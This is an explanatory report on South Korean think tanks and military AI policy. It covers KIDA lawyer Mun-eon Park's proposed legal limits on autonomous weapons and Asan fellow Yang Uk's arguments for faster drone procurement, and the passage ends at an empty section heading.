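# South Korean think tanks on military AI: KIDA, the Asan Institute and others

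## The institutes and the decisions they try to influence

South Korea's armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch parts of the border with North Korea, and the defence ministry plans to build it into command systems, drones and combat aircraft. Researchers at a few South Korean institutes advise the government on military AI, and some of them think its approach is wrong. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) works for the defence ministry, while the Asan Institute for Policy Studies is private. Their researchers have written about rules for autonomous weapons, how quickly the military buys technology, the risk of escalation with North Korea, and how South Korea could help shape international rules.

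An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A border camera that picks out an intruder and alerts a guard is not one, because it does not attack. Human control means people's ability to understand, review and stop what a weapon does in time to affect the outcome. Control is only nominal when a person formally approves an attack but cannot in practice check the machine's decision, as when an officer has a few seconds to accept a target proposed by software and cannot see the evidence behind it. In *인공지능(AI)의 군사적 이용 문제에서 한국의 리더십을 기대한다*, written for the Asan Institute, 심 (2023) asked who would be responsible if biased data or a faulty algorithm led a weapon to fire on civilians, and at what stage human control has to begin.

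### KIDA and the Asan Institute

The South Korean government founded KIDA in 1979 and funds it, according to *Korea Institute for Defense Analyses*, an entry in On Think Tanks' international directory of policy institutes. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) lists KIDA among public institutions whose assignments it describes. KIDA's include the security environment, military strategy, weapons selection, acquisition policy, the defence workforce and defence science management.

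KIDA's work on weapons brings it close to spending decisions. In 2021, when the navy wanted a light aircraft carrier, KIDA had to check whether the estimated total cost was sound and report by August, before the government sent its budget to the National Assembly. A separate academic body, the Korean Association of International Politics, was to examine whether the country needed the ship, according to Asia Business Daily's *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development*.

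KIDA says on its website that it conducts more than 200 research projects a year. Since 2019 it has published summaries of selected projects in a series called KIDA Brief, so outsiders can read about part of the work the ministry sees. It also publishes an academic quarterly, *The Korean Journal of Defense Analysis*, which dates from 1989, and a newsletter on defence policy for readers abroad, including members and staff of the US Congress.

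KIDA is therefore not independent of the government in the way a university or a private institute can be. Its researchers know the programmes well and probably have reason to be tactful about them, but individuals can still disagree in public. Suon Choi's *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026) surveys the country's military AI and warns that some of it could make a conflict harder to contain. Choi is a research fellow at KIDA. She has also served as a research fellow on the ministry's special advisory committee for defence innovation, and as an adviser to a subcommittee on the same subject. Such appointments are one ordinary way for think tank staff to influence policy, and meetings are another. When the vice minister chaired a conference on defence AI in August 2025, deputy heads of the national defence research institutes took part alongside the directors of the ministry and the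 services, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*.

Chung Mong-joon, its honorary chairman, established the Asan Institute on 11 February 2008 in memory of Chung Ju-yung, who founded the Hyundai Group and used "Asan" as a pen name. The institute describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and On Think Tanks lists it as a non-profit with no institutional affiliation. Its chairman, Yoon Young-kwan, was foreign minister in 2003 and 2004, according to the institute. Chung Mong-joon sat in the National Assembly for many years and has long been the largest shareholder in the Hyundai shipbuilding group, whose yards build warships for the navy. These connections do not show that money shapes what Asan's researchers write, but they are relevant when the researchers write about arms purchases.

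The Asan Institute has no assigned role in the ministry's decisions, so it has to persuade from outside. Its publications suit that purpose and include short issue briefs, longer reports, an electronic journal, conference proceedings, a security outlook and books.

Three other bodies contribute to the debate. The Korea Research Institute for Defense Technology Planning and Advancement (KRIT) is a public institute that plans and assesses military technology. *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰*, by Kim (2023), a member of its technology assessment team, reviews the country's work on core technologies for defence AI. The Institute for National Security Strategy belongs to the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency. *인공지능과 국가안보*, by 윤 (2024), a researcher there, treats AI both as something a state must protect and as a means of threatening the state. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network,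 which published Choi's survey, is an independent non-profit network based in Seoul with a particular interest in reducing nuclear risks.

### Why military AI is pressing

South Korea relies on conscripts, and a low birth rate has left it with fewer young men to call up. In *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), a Ministry of National Defense statement on a meeting that November, the then defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, presented AI as an essential part of the answer to falling troop numbers, along with a restructuring of units and personnel. The obvious place to start is guard duty, where AI now replaces or assists human sentries on the coast and along the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two Koreas. Choi describes how AI analyses surveillance footage at the 22nd Infantry Division and other front-line units.

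North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles create a different need, for speed. South Korea's response is its three-axis system, a plan to strike missiles before launch, intercept them in flight, and retaliate. Before a launch, AI would identify and track targets. During an attack, it would predict a missile's path, filter out false alarms and assign interceptors. Afterwards, it would help commanders choose targets for retaliation and assess the damage. The government raised spending on the system by 21 per cent in 2026 and has proposed a further 29 per cent increase for 2027, according to *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (이, 2026), a report on the defence ministry's 7 October briefing to parliament. In the same briefing, the ministry described new North Korean minefields and fences along the military demarcation line and promised closer surveillance there.

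South Korea controls its own forces in peacetime, but in a war an American general would lead the combined South Korean and US command. The two governments have agreed to transfer wartime command to South Korea once certain conditions are met. Choi gives 2028 as the target. The ministry was more guarded in October 2026, saying it would settle the date after testing whether the future combined command, under a South Korean general, was fully capable.

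A South Korean commander would need to see the whole battlefield and direct American units as well as Korean ones. The allies have used the Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System since 2015, and the defence firm Hanwha Systems won a 93.7 billion won contract to upgrade it. The new version would collect battlefield data, analyse the situation with AI and offer commanders automated support for their decisions. The military hopes to have it working by 2029. If both dates hold, South Korea would take over wartime command about a year before the upgraded system was ready.

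That network fires nothing, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it could still affect human control. If commanders come to rely on its assessments and have little time to question them, their approval of a strike could become a formality, even if no weapon fires without an order. Companies are developing systems that come closer to the definition. Hanwha is developing a weapon, due in 2029, that would use AI in flight to find targets and launch attack drones at them. Korea Aerospace Industries is working on an AI pilot, K-AILOT, that would detect targets, analyse the battle and propose a response. Whether either is an autonomous weapon system depends on whether a person must approve each attack after the machine has chosen its target, which product descriptions rarely specify.

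### The ministry, DAPA and the money

Two public bodies equip the armed forces. The defence ministry sets policy, including the general rules for acquisition, and buys many ordinary commercial goods. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), a separate agency supervised by the ministry, buys the weapons. It also runs weapons projects, plans and budgets weapons research, and makes policy for the arms industry. The army, navy and air force use the resulting weapons but do not run these programmes.

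This arrangement suits battle tanks better than software. The same image-recognition program might count as a commercial computing product in one project and as part of a weapon in another, and it needs updates long after delivery. Critics at Asan and elsewhere say the process is too slow. Choi reports a related diagnosis, that there are too few staff and that responsibility for AI is split among the ministry, DAPA, the services and the research institutes, with nobody in overall charge.

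The government has tried to fix the second problem first. By August 2025 the ministry had gathered its AI work in one office and planned to let private-sector candidates apply to head it. On 2 January 2026 it created a Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau, responsible for AI policy and data strategy, and a new deputy minister post with authority over AI in combat forces, logistics and information systems. Choi expects quicker decisions as a result. The ministry told parliament that the change lets it coordinate the entire process from acquisition to operation. But the reorganisation left DAPA separate from the ministry, and coordinating DAPA gives the ministry less power than running it would.

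The National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, sits above the ministry and coordinates AI policy across government. Its action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), made defence one of twelve strategic areas. The draft of December 2025 contained seven tasks and 21 recommendations for defence, including a military AI data centre and a dedicated law. The committee also planned a chief AI officer for defence, reasoning that without one nobody could mobilise the budget and data or be held to account.

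Data has been a particular obstacle because secrecy rules kept private developers away from most of what the military collects. In response, the ministry planned to open five secure sites in October 2026 where companies and researchers can work with defence data after the military has removed identifying details: one for the Joint Chiefs of Staff at Yongsan in Seoul, two for the army at Pangyo and Daejeon, one for the navy and marines at Busan, and one for the air force at Yangjae. In July, 강 (2026) reported in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수* that a separate project would let AI systems learn from classified material on the ministry's own computers. In September, the ministry tied such plans to what it calls "sovereign AI", a capability that South Korea develops for itself, according to 오 (2026) in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*.

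The sums have grown quickly from a small base:

| Budget item | Amount | Change on the year before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI programmes of the ministry and DAPA, 2026 | 142.7 billion won | four times as much | Choi |
| Future Defense Technology Project, 2026 | 349.5 billion won | up about 40% | Choi |
| All defence research and development, 2026 | about 5.84 trillion won | up about 950 billion won | Choi |
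| Platform for AI on classified data, about 15 months | about 21.4 billion won | new contract | 강 |
| Weapons and force improvement, 2027 (proposed) | 22.7 trillion won | up 13.8% | 이 |
| Whole defence budget, 2027 (proposed) | 73.3 trillion won | up 8.2% | 이 |

The first figure covers command and control, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving. Even after quadrupling, it equals only about one-fortieth of the research and development budget. Larger weapons projects probably include other AI work, so the figure is a better guide to priorities than to total spending.

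### The missing law

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, excludes defence and national security. In December 2025, the strategy committee planned to have a Defense AI Framework Act before parliament in the first quarter of 2026 and in force by the second quarter.

On 27 January, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a bill, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). Its lead sponsors were Yu Yong-weon of the conservative People Power Party and Boo Seung-chan of the governing Democratic Party, as Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026) reported. The bill would require a national strategy for developing defence AI and create a legal framework for its safe use.

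The second quarter then passed without a vote to enact it. In its October briefing the ministry set a new target of the end of 2026 and said it wanted the law to make military AI safe and reliable in development and use. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) sets out the principles for all AI legislation that the strategy committee adopted on 6 November. Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's full four years, and the committee wanted ministries to amend existing laws before proposing new ones. It made an exception for defence, where it considered the lack of a law a gap to fill.

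Both parties support the framework act, so it will probably pass eventually, but an act of this kind can settle who draws up a strategy and still leave open what a weapon may do without a person's approval. Park, a lawyer at KIDA, has proposed rules on that question.

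## A KIDA lawyer's rules for autonomous weapons

Mun-eon Park was a military lawyer for 19 years, retired as a colonel in 2020 and now works at KIDA. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Seoul National University on whether international law permits autonomous weapons. His profile at HCSS, a Dutch research centre, also lists papers on proportionality and on the legal review of weapons. In *Restrictions on AI Weapons in Specific Situations* (2025), Park tried to work out when armed forces could use an autonomous weapon and when they should not, because he thought the debate had not moved beyond abstract principles. The note appeared in a series for the Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch government launched, but does not represent the commission's views.

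The law of war bans some weapons outright because by their nature they cause unnecessary suffering. Others are lawful, but soldiers can use them unlawfully, and Park puts AI weapons in this second group. He argues that international law does not ban them as such, but that armed forces must not use them where the weapons cannot comply with the law's basic principles. He would also ban in principle any fully autonomous weapon, by which he means one that leaves people no control. According to Perrin's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (2025), the UN General Assembly mentioned a similar approach in December 2024, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

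Park would apply civilian standards to military AI unrelated to weapons, such as logistics or training software. If such software feeds into a weapon, or could harm civilians in special circumstances, he wants it to undergo the same review as a weapon. The upgraded allied command network might therefore need a weapons review if commanders used its recommendations to choose targets.

### Why human control is the test

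Park concedes that human control is not a legal concept, but he relies on it because legal responsibility is hard to establish without it. To hold a person responsible for an unlawful killing, a court looks for intent or negligence. If a weapon chose its victim in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be neither, and the court may also find no causal link between the person's actions and the death. Park cites his own 2024 article on command responsibility for this argument.

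Not everyone accepts that autonomous weapons create such a gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that targeting mistakes inevitably leave one. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence department centre in Hawaii, blames any gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Neither view weakens Park's much, because he also thinks armed forces can avoid the gap by not using weapons they cannot control.

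Park worries more about nominal human control than about an open lack of control, because nominal control looks real. When an operator approves an attack under nominal control, the operator has formally killed the enemy soldier, but in Park's view the machine actually did. He would therefore apply the rules for autonomous weapons to any AI weapon under nominal control. Real control requires an operator who can follow in real time what data the weapon has collected and which target it has selected, and who can stop the attack.

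This means a weapon that fires without human approval could be acceptable if its operator understands what it is doing and can call it off, while one that needs approval for every shot could be unacceptable if the operator has no way to judge whether to give it.

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous killing violates human dignity because a machine cannot understand the value of a life and its algorithms reduce people to data points. Park answers that an AI weapon may kill if its use complies with the law of war. Yet he accepts part of the objection, since he calls killing under nominal control a violation of human dignity. His position is consistent only if the supervisor of an autonomous weapon remains, in substance, the person who kills. That is hard to show when the weapon picks the target and the supervisor merely refrains from stopping it. An operator who has studied the target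 and lets the attack proceed has arguably made a decision, but one who is watching twenty drones probably has not.

Kyungho Song, a political theorist at Yonsei University, starts *The Political Philosophy of REAIM* from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how force is justified. He argues that military action has to be justifiable, so a weapon's users need explainable AI, meaning software whose reasons people can follow. Park asks for something similar, but he says the operator needs the information early enough to prevent a violation, in a form that can be seen or heard and understood. A log that lets engineers reconstruct an attack a week later might help to justify or condemn it, as Song wants, but it would not give Park's operator any control. The Asser Institute's *Unpacking explainability in military artificial intelligence* notes that others doubt explainability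 is worth much in military AI.

Song also thinks human oversight and command responsibility can close the responsibility gap. But command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish, fits machines badly. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* points out that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a subordinate differs in kind from controlling a weapon. It would be simpler to judge commanders on their own decision to use the weapon, which would again depend on what they could foresee and stop.

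### Whom and what the weapon may attack

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Park thinks AI weapons that combine video, sound and biometric data may be better than people at telling a uniformed, armed soldier from a civilian. It is harder to identify people whose status is not visible, such as militia without uniforms, medics, chaplains, and soldiers who have lost the will or ability to fight. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting are lawful targets, but taking part can include carrying supplies or gathering intelligence as well as shooting. A man with a rifle may be defending himself, and a person beside a gun may be a human shield. States and courts have not settled all of these questions, and Park does not want software to settle them because it might produce different answers in different situations.

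He would therefore allow autonomous attacks where only enemy combatants are present or where they look clearly different from civilians. He cites urban warfare as a setting that meets neither condition. Seoul and its suburbs lie close to the border, so the rule would bar autonomous attacks in much of the area where South Korea might have to fight. It would still allow them on the open sea and in most of the Demilitarized Zone.

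An object is a lawful target if it contributes to the enemy's military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Park is most comfortable with planned targets, probably because staff have time to check them before the mission. He would restrict attacks on targets of opportunity, which are found during the mission, and on time-limited targets, which will soon move or disappear. A truck-mounted North Korean missile launcher is a time-limited target, and South Korea's plan to strike missiles before launch depends on hitting such launchers quickly. Park does not rule out using autonomous weapons against them, but he would require continuous human control.

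### Weighing military gain against civilian harm

Proportionality allows an attack to harm civilians, within limits. As quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), it forbids attacks whose expected civilian deaths, injuries, damage to property, "or a combination thereof", would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is difficult for a machine to judge because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.

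Park begins by narrowing what counts as military advantage and what counts as civilian harm. Many states measure military advantage over an attack as a whole. For autonomous weapons, he would count only the advantage that follows directly from destroying the particular target, since a large enough strategic goal could excuse almost any number of civilian deaths. He also leaves out harm that is indirect or slow to appear, unless it is clear, because it is hard to predict, though he expects to include it as AI improves. The narrower view of advantage protects civilians, but leaving out such harm, which includes the effects of losing electricity, water or sanitation, puts them at greater risk.

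He then argues that the economic value of destroyed buildings can be calculated objectively from their number, area and type, but the value of lives cannot. He writes that a commander-in-chief and a civilian are equally precious, though their deaths may differ in military advantage, and that a machine should not make that comparison. The table below follows the one in his note, which draws on an article he published in 2019.

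| Military gain | No civilian harm | Only civilian buildings damaged | Civilian casualties, with or without damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military facilities destroyed | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Enemy combatants killed | Possible | Depends on the situation | Impossible |
| Both | Possible | Depends on the situation | Impossible |

When an attack on a military facility would damage civilian buildings, Park allows autonomous use only if the gain clearly outweighs the damage. He also excludes attacks that would do significant and prolonged environmental damage. When soldiers would die and civilian buildings would be destroyed, the losses can't be compared numerically, so he relies on military necessity and allows the attack unless the damage to civilians is significant. His last column is stricter than the law, under which some civilian deaths are permissible if they are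 not excessive.

Park's text is less strict than his table here. Where an attack would kill both combatants and civilians, he writes that autonomous weapons "must be limited and subject to human approval", while the table rules out their use. The two can be reconciled, because a weapon that needs an officer's approval to attack is no longer acting autonomously in Park's sense. Only an officer may weigh the lives at stake and then order the strike. This is probably what he means, though he confuses the point by writing elsewhere of autonomous weapons used with approval.

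The column for buildings has a different problem, which is that a building's floor area does not reveal its military value. The value of a depot, for example, depends on whether the shells inside fit the guns at the front. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, describes proportionality as a matter of complex, contextual judgment, and that applies to objects too. Park's best defence is that he has lopsided cases in mind, such as a large number of military facilities against a few civilian ones. In those cases, a moderate error in valuing either side would not change the answer.

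Other Korean researchers have tried to extend the arithmetic. In *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (In Compliance Magazine, 2025), a team at Chung-Ang University presented a formula for AI fighter pilots that combines national ethical principles, the law of armed conflict and tactical factors such as urgency into a score. The team ran it on 38 air combat scenarios with randomly varied battlefield conditions. The score was fairly steady in most scenarios but varied widely in some where the priority among legal principles was unclear, and the team wanted a human to decide in the least stable group. That supports Park's caution. The team also considered the most stable group suitable for full automation, but stability doesn't justify that, because a formula can give the same wrong answer every time. It is also hard to see why urgency should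 affect a legal score.

KIDA did not build this model. The Chung-Ang team cites a more modest 2023 study in KIDA's journal *Defense Policy Research*, which ranked ethical principles for defence AI using the analytic hierarchy process. In this method, people compare items two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. KIDA's five principles were human dignity, controllability, safety, responsibility and explicability. Three have close counterparts among the seven principles that the government adopted for AI generally in August 2026, which The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) lists. Controllability has no direct equivalent there, and it is the one Park's rules depend on.

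### Testing, legal review and lost communications

Precaution is the duty to take all possible steps to spare civilians. Park applies this duty to a weapon's whole life, from design and production to training its operators and responding to accidents. Because software makes the weapon autonomous, he puts most weight on testing the software and confirming that it does what its developers intended.

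Park treats the legal review of weapons as one means of enforcing this. Reviewers first ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon. If none does, they ask whether it may cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or disproportionately, or seriously damage the environment, and whether it is consistent with current and future trends in the law. Rim (2019) adds in *A Study on the Dehumanization of Warfare and Human Rights* that states should check a new weapon against the principle of humanity and the dictates of public conscience before deploying it. Autonomous weapons are harder to review because a software update can change their behaviour. Park does not say how large an update must be to require a new review.

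South Korea was poorly prepared to apply his standard when he wrote. The Defense Technology Quality Institute launched a working group on safety and reliability standards for AI weapons in July 2025, three months after his note, according to Financial News' *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched* (2025). Pressure to shorten testing could make the standard even harder to meet.

Park's most concrete rule is that a weapon must not use lethal force if jamming or anything else cuts its link to its operator. It may defend itself, but only by non-lethal means. Park generally allows tasks such as mine clearance without a link, so an unmanned submarine that loses contact could keep sweeping mines but must not fire torpedoes.

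Park does not accept preprogrammed safeguards as a substitute for the operator. *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous System Attack UAVs and How to Overcome Them* (Kim, 2024), by an army major, proposes one such safeguard, an "ethical governor". This software would check during the mission whether an attack drone's actions complied with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the software worked well, the drone might commit fewer violations than a frightened soldier. But Park wants someone to be answerable when it fails, and having the drone check itself does not make anyone answerable.

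### The five recommendations

Park ends with five recommendations, which in substance are as follows:

1. Armed forces may use autonomous weapons where only enemy combatants are present, or where they can clearly tell combatants from civilians. They should not use them where civilians are hard to tell from regular or irregular fighters, or where protected civilians are mixed with civilians who have joined the fighting.
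2. They may use them against military installations and munitions. Planned targets are acceptable, but attacks on targets of opportunity and time-limited targets need limits. Sensitive targets, civilian targets and dual-use facilities or objects, which serve both civilians and the military, are forbidden.
3. They may use them where an attack brings a military advantage and no civilian harm, or where the advantage mathematically outweighs the damage to civilians. As an exception, they may attack enemy combatants even if this destroys small parts of civilian facilities.
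4. They should not use them where the results are unpredictable, for instance because nobody has evaluated and validated the software, or because operators cannot objectively verify what the weapon can do.
5. They should not use them if people cannot understand the AI's information and decisions or review them in time. Lethal force is forbidden where communications are lost, or underwater where they are impossible.

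The list leaves out one absolute rule from the body of the note, that AI must never decide to use weapons of mass destruction, even in self-defence.

### An ammunition depot, a power station and a jammed drone

Suppose South Korean planners want an autonomous drone to destroy an ammunition depot beside an empty civilian warehouse. The depot is a planned military target, and at worst the attack destroys one civilian building. Park's rules allow the attack if the stored ammunition is clearly worth more than the warehouse, testers have validated the software and the link holds. If soldiers are guarding the depot, the case moves down the table to "depends on the situation". If a night watchman is in the warehouse, the rules forbid an autonomous attack, so somebody has to keep checking that the warehouse is empty until the drone strikes.

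Park's note gives two different rules for autonomous attacks on a target such as a power station that supplies both a city and an army headquarters. The second recommendation in his conclusion forbids them, but in the body he writes that such attacks "should be authorized with human approval".

The reply that worked for mixed casualties also works here. An officer may choose the power station, but the machine may not. This works only if the officer approves that particular station. If an officer could approve a whole mission in advance and let the drone find dual-use targets, the ban would have no effect. The officer also needs time to find out what else the station supplies, or the approval is nominal. Because Park leaves out much indirect harm, the officer should not rely on the machine's estimate of the damage, which might include a wrecked turbine hall but leave out a hospital that lost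 power.

In the last case, the enemy jams an attack drone's link as it approaches a column of tanks. Under Park's rule, the drone must not fire. But jamming is a main reason to want autonomy, because cutting the link cannot stop a drone that doesn't need one. The rule would also give the enemy an easy defence. Hanwha's planned drone-launching weapon could lose much of its value against an opponent with good jammers.

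Park could answer that nobody can recall a jammed drone. If the tank crews surrender, or refugees join the road, the operator will neither know nor be able to act. Under his rule, the armed forces could still build links that are harder to jam, and let a cut-off drone fly home. But his wording forbids lethal force whenever communications fail, even if the drone is continuing towards a tank an operator has already picked out. That drone is not selecting a target, so on Park's definition it is arguably not autonomous at that moment. Adding an exception for this case would answer much of the military objection, but it would mean accepting that nobody could call off the final approach.

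Missile defence is a harder test, because time can run out even when the link works. Jeon Woo-jeong, a law professor at KAIST, has urged more research on problems that include keeping meaningful human control when forces have seconds to respond to an enemy's AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Military AI Concerns' Professor Jeon Woo-jeong of KAIST, First Korean Legal Scholar*. Read literally, Park's fifth recommendation would forbid an autonomous interceptor whose operator has no time to review the decision to fire. Few South Korean officers would accept that with a missile heading for Seoul. Park's reasoning for exempting mine clearance could also cover the interceptor, since it aims at an object with nobody on board, but he would have to write that exception into the rule, along with limits on where the debris may fall.

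## The Asan Institute's case for faster procurement

Park would keep an autonomous weapon out of use until somebody has validated its software. But Yang Uk, a research fellow at the Asan Institute, thinks South Korea's testing and production already take far too long for software that changes every few weeks or months. He also thinks the armed forces are wrong to buy small numbers of expensive aircraft and vehicles when armies in Ukraine and the Gulf use up cheap drones like ammunition.

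Yang has spent more than 20 years in the arms business and private military companies, one of which he founded, and has advised the defence ministry, DAPA and the armed services. His newspaper and magazine columns carry a note that they do not represent the institute's official opinion, so the Asan case for faster procurement is largely his own.

### From too few soldiers to slow software

Yang's argument began with the shortage of conscripts. In *미래 방산시장을 준비해야* (2022), he wrote that the number of men available for military service each year would fall from about 280,000 to about 130,000 by around 2038, and that even a force of 350,000 would be hard to sustain by the 2040s. The arms industry would suffer too, because it relies on large orders from the army at home for economies of scale in tanks and howitzers. Yang wanted the industry to move into AI and unmanned weapons before it lost that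 advantage.

Two months earlier, in *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야* (2022), Yang had backed the previous government's plan for manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed vehicles or aircraft operate with drones or robots. Under the ministry's three-stage roadmap, AI would analyse surveillance images by 2023 and help to run semi-autonomous combat vehicles and boats by 2027. From 2028 it would be fully autonomous and also make decisions. Park would forbid this if it left people no control. Because a weapon takes about ten years to reach the troops and the presidency changes every five, Yang argued that the plan had to convince the next government as well.

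Yang gave a more urgent reason for faster procurement in *이란 전쟁이 韓 국방에 던진 질문은* (May 2026), a column on that year's war between the United States and Iran. He argued that a weapon is no longer a finished product. Software updates had immediately improved how well drones found targets and evaded jamming, he wrote, and the military had quickly adopted commercial AI. South Korean procedure still assumes years of trials followed by mass production. Yang fears that the forces will buy AI and use it in the old way, as an extra function on existing equipment.

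He names no particular update, and his short column is weak evidence about a war that was then less than three months old. But Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draw a similar lesson from Ukraine. An advantage gained from AI can vanish there within months because the enemy finds a countermeasure, so an army that needs years to approve a change would always have outdated systems.

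Yang wants the forces to treat weapons as platforms that they keep updating. They would need "data lakes", which are large shared stores of raw data, and cloud computing to train and distribute new versions. They would also need civilian AI companies, which he says stay away because they cannot get military data, have few places to test their products and face complicated certification. The ministry's five secure data sites go some way towards meeting the first complaint, but not the third. (Yang also wants limits on how fast AI acts in a crisis, which is a separate matter from how fast the state buys it.)

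### What the cost table shows

Yang argues for quantity in *South Korea's Drone Security* (2026), the English summary of a longer Korean brief that Asan published in May. Ukraine obtained about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, and wants 8 million in 2026. North Korea sent troops to fight against Ukraine and workers to Russian drone factories. Yang expects it to apply what it learned by sending thousands of small drones against front-line posts and hundreds of long-range ones further south. South Korea's air defences would use so many interceptors on the drones that they would have too few left for the ballistic missiles that followed.

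South Korea has about 1,200 military drones. Its air defences were built mainly to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles. Yang says the front-line units that have jammers and drone detectors lack the doctrine and network to use them together.

He bases his economic argument on a table of costs from the war in Ukraine, which he credits to a 2025 paper by Laviniu Bojor and colleagues. The final column below, added here, shows what happens if only one drone in ten succeeds.

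| Drone | Cost | Target | Target's cost | Yang's ratio | If one in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone flown by video link | $1,000 | Tank | $5,000,000 | 5,000 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| Small attack drone flown by video link | $1,000 | Armoured vehicle | $1,500,000 | 1,500 to 1 | 150 to 1 |
| Shahed-136 long-range attack drone | $30,000 | Patriot PAC-3 | $4,000,000 | 133 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
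| Lancet attack drone | $35,000 | M777 howitzer | $3,000,000 | 86 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Terra A1 interceptor drone | $3,000 | Shahed-136 | $30,000 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Yang's ratio is the target's cost divided by the cost of one drone, so it holds only if every drone destroys its target. If only one in ten does, the attacker spends $10,000 on ten drones for each $5 million tank destroyed, and the ratio falls to 500 to 1, which still strongly favors the attacker. The drones would cost more than the tank only if fewer than one in 5,000 succeeded.

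The interceptor has much less room for failure. If it succeeds one time in ten, it only breaks even, although shooting down a Shahed may be worth far more than $30,000 if it was heading for a power station. South Korea would depend heavily on such interceptors, since Yang wants cheap interceptors and lasers to replace missiles that cost hundreds of millions of won each.

The Patriot row is different because, in the attacks Yang describes, the Shahed does not need to hit anything. The defender loses a $4 million missile by shooting it down. The defender's losses depend on how often it has to use a Patriot, which could be rarely if it has enough cheap interceptors.

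The table also leaves out the crews, the surveillance drones that find the targets and the cost of resisting jamming. A low success rate shrinks Yang's ratios but strengthens his case for more drone factories. If one drone in ten succeeds, destroying 1,000 vehicles takes 10,000 drones. That is more than eight times South Korea's fleet, most of which was not bought to be expendable.

Autonomy is one way to improve the odds. According to Goussac and Boulanin, Ukraine already uses drones that can carry out part of an attack after being jammed. Park's rule on lost links would forbid this.

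### Who would build the drones

Yang partly blames South Korea's weak drone industry on a rule meant to protect small companies. From the mid-2000s, the acquisition system treated military drones as a business for small and medium-sized firms and restricted larger ones. That kept out the companies that knew how to integrate complex systems and produce them in quantity. The small firms received too few orders to grow, and investors could not be sure of getting their money back. Yang writes that the government abolished the rule only in 2020.

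The rule probably explains less than Yang suggests. He acknowledges that orders were small in those years, so a large company would also have had little reason to build a factory for them. Six years after the rule ended, the industry still had not grown much. Yang cites a January 2026 newspaper report on a firm that ran up debts of 7 billion won making drones for the military. Opening the market to Hyundai or Hanwha does not help much if the forces order a few dozen aircraft at a time.

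The government has since promised larger orders. In *한·미·일 드론 협력은 선택 아닌 필수* (2026), a June column, Yang mentions a strategy to create 2 trillion won of demand for drones over five years, or 400 billion won a year. At roughly 1,400 won to the dollar, that would buy fewer than 300,000 of the $1,000 drones in his table each year, even if the government bought nothing else. Ukraine obtained more than ten times as many in 2025. South Korea is at peace and does not need Ukraine's numbers now, so Yang cares more about how quickly factories could expand in a war than about the size of the stockpile.

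Those factories would need parts, and South Korea relies heavily on China for them. Yang wants South Korea to make more of its own motors, batteries, sensors and communications modules, and to build a joint supply chain with the United States and Japan. South Korea would make short-range attack drones, Japan would make naval drones and key components, and the United States would supply the AI for autonomous operation. The three would agree on common standards and promise to produce for one another in a crisis. The United States and Japan are already planning to build American-designed drones in Japan, so Yang fears that South Korea will be left out.

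This would reduce the risk that China stops deliveries, but a Korean factory waiting for Japanese batteries would still depend on open sea routes and on Tokyo not wanting the batteries for itself. The promise of wartime production is therefore the most important part of Yang's proposal, and probably the hardest to negotiate.

### The 500,000 drone warriors

Yang sharply criticises the ministry's "500,000 drone warriors" policy, which he describes as a plan for every member of the armed forces to be able to learn to fly a drone and earn any licence needed. He objects that the policy teaches basic flying without explaining how units would use drones in battle, and that South Korean industry struggles to supply even the training aircraft. With about 1,200 military drones in service, there would be more than 400 trained pilots for each one.

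Choi, the KIDA researcher, writes instead of 500,000 war drones. Yang's version is almost certainly right, because the policy's Korean name uses *yangseong*, a word for training people, and 500,000 is roughly the size of the armed forces. The difference matters because training half a million pilots would not create the mass force Yang is asking for, whereas half a million drones would come close. The training could still be useful if his factories were ever built, since their drones would need pilots.

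### Getting from a prototype to an order

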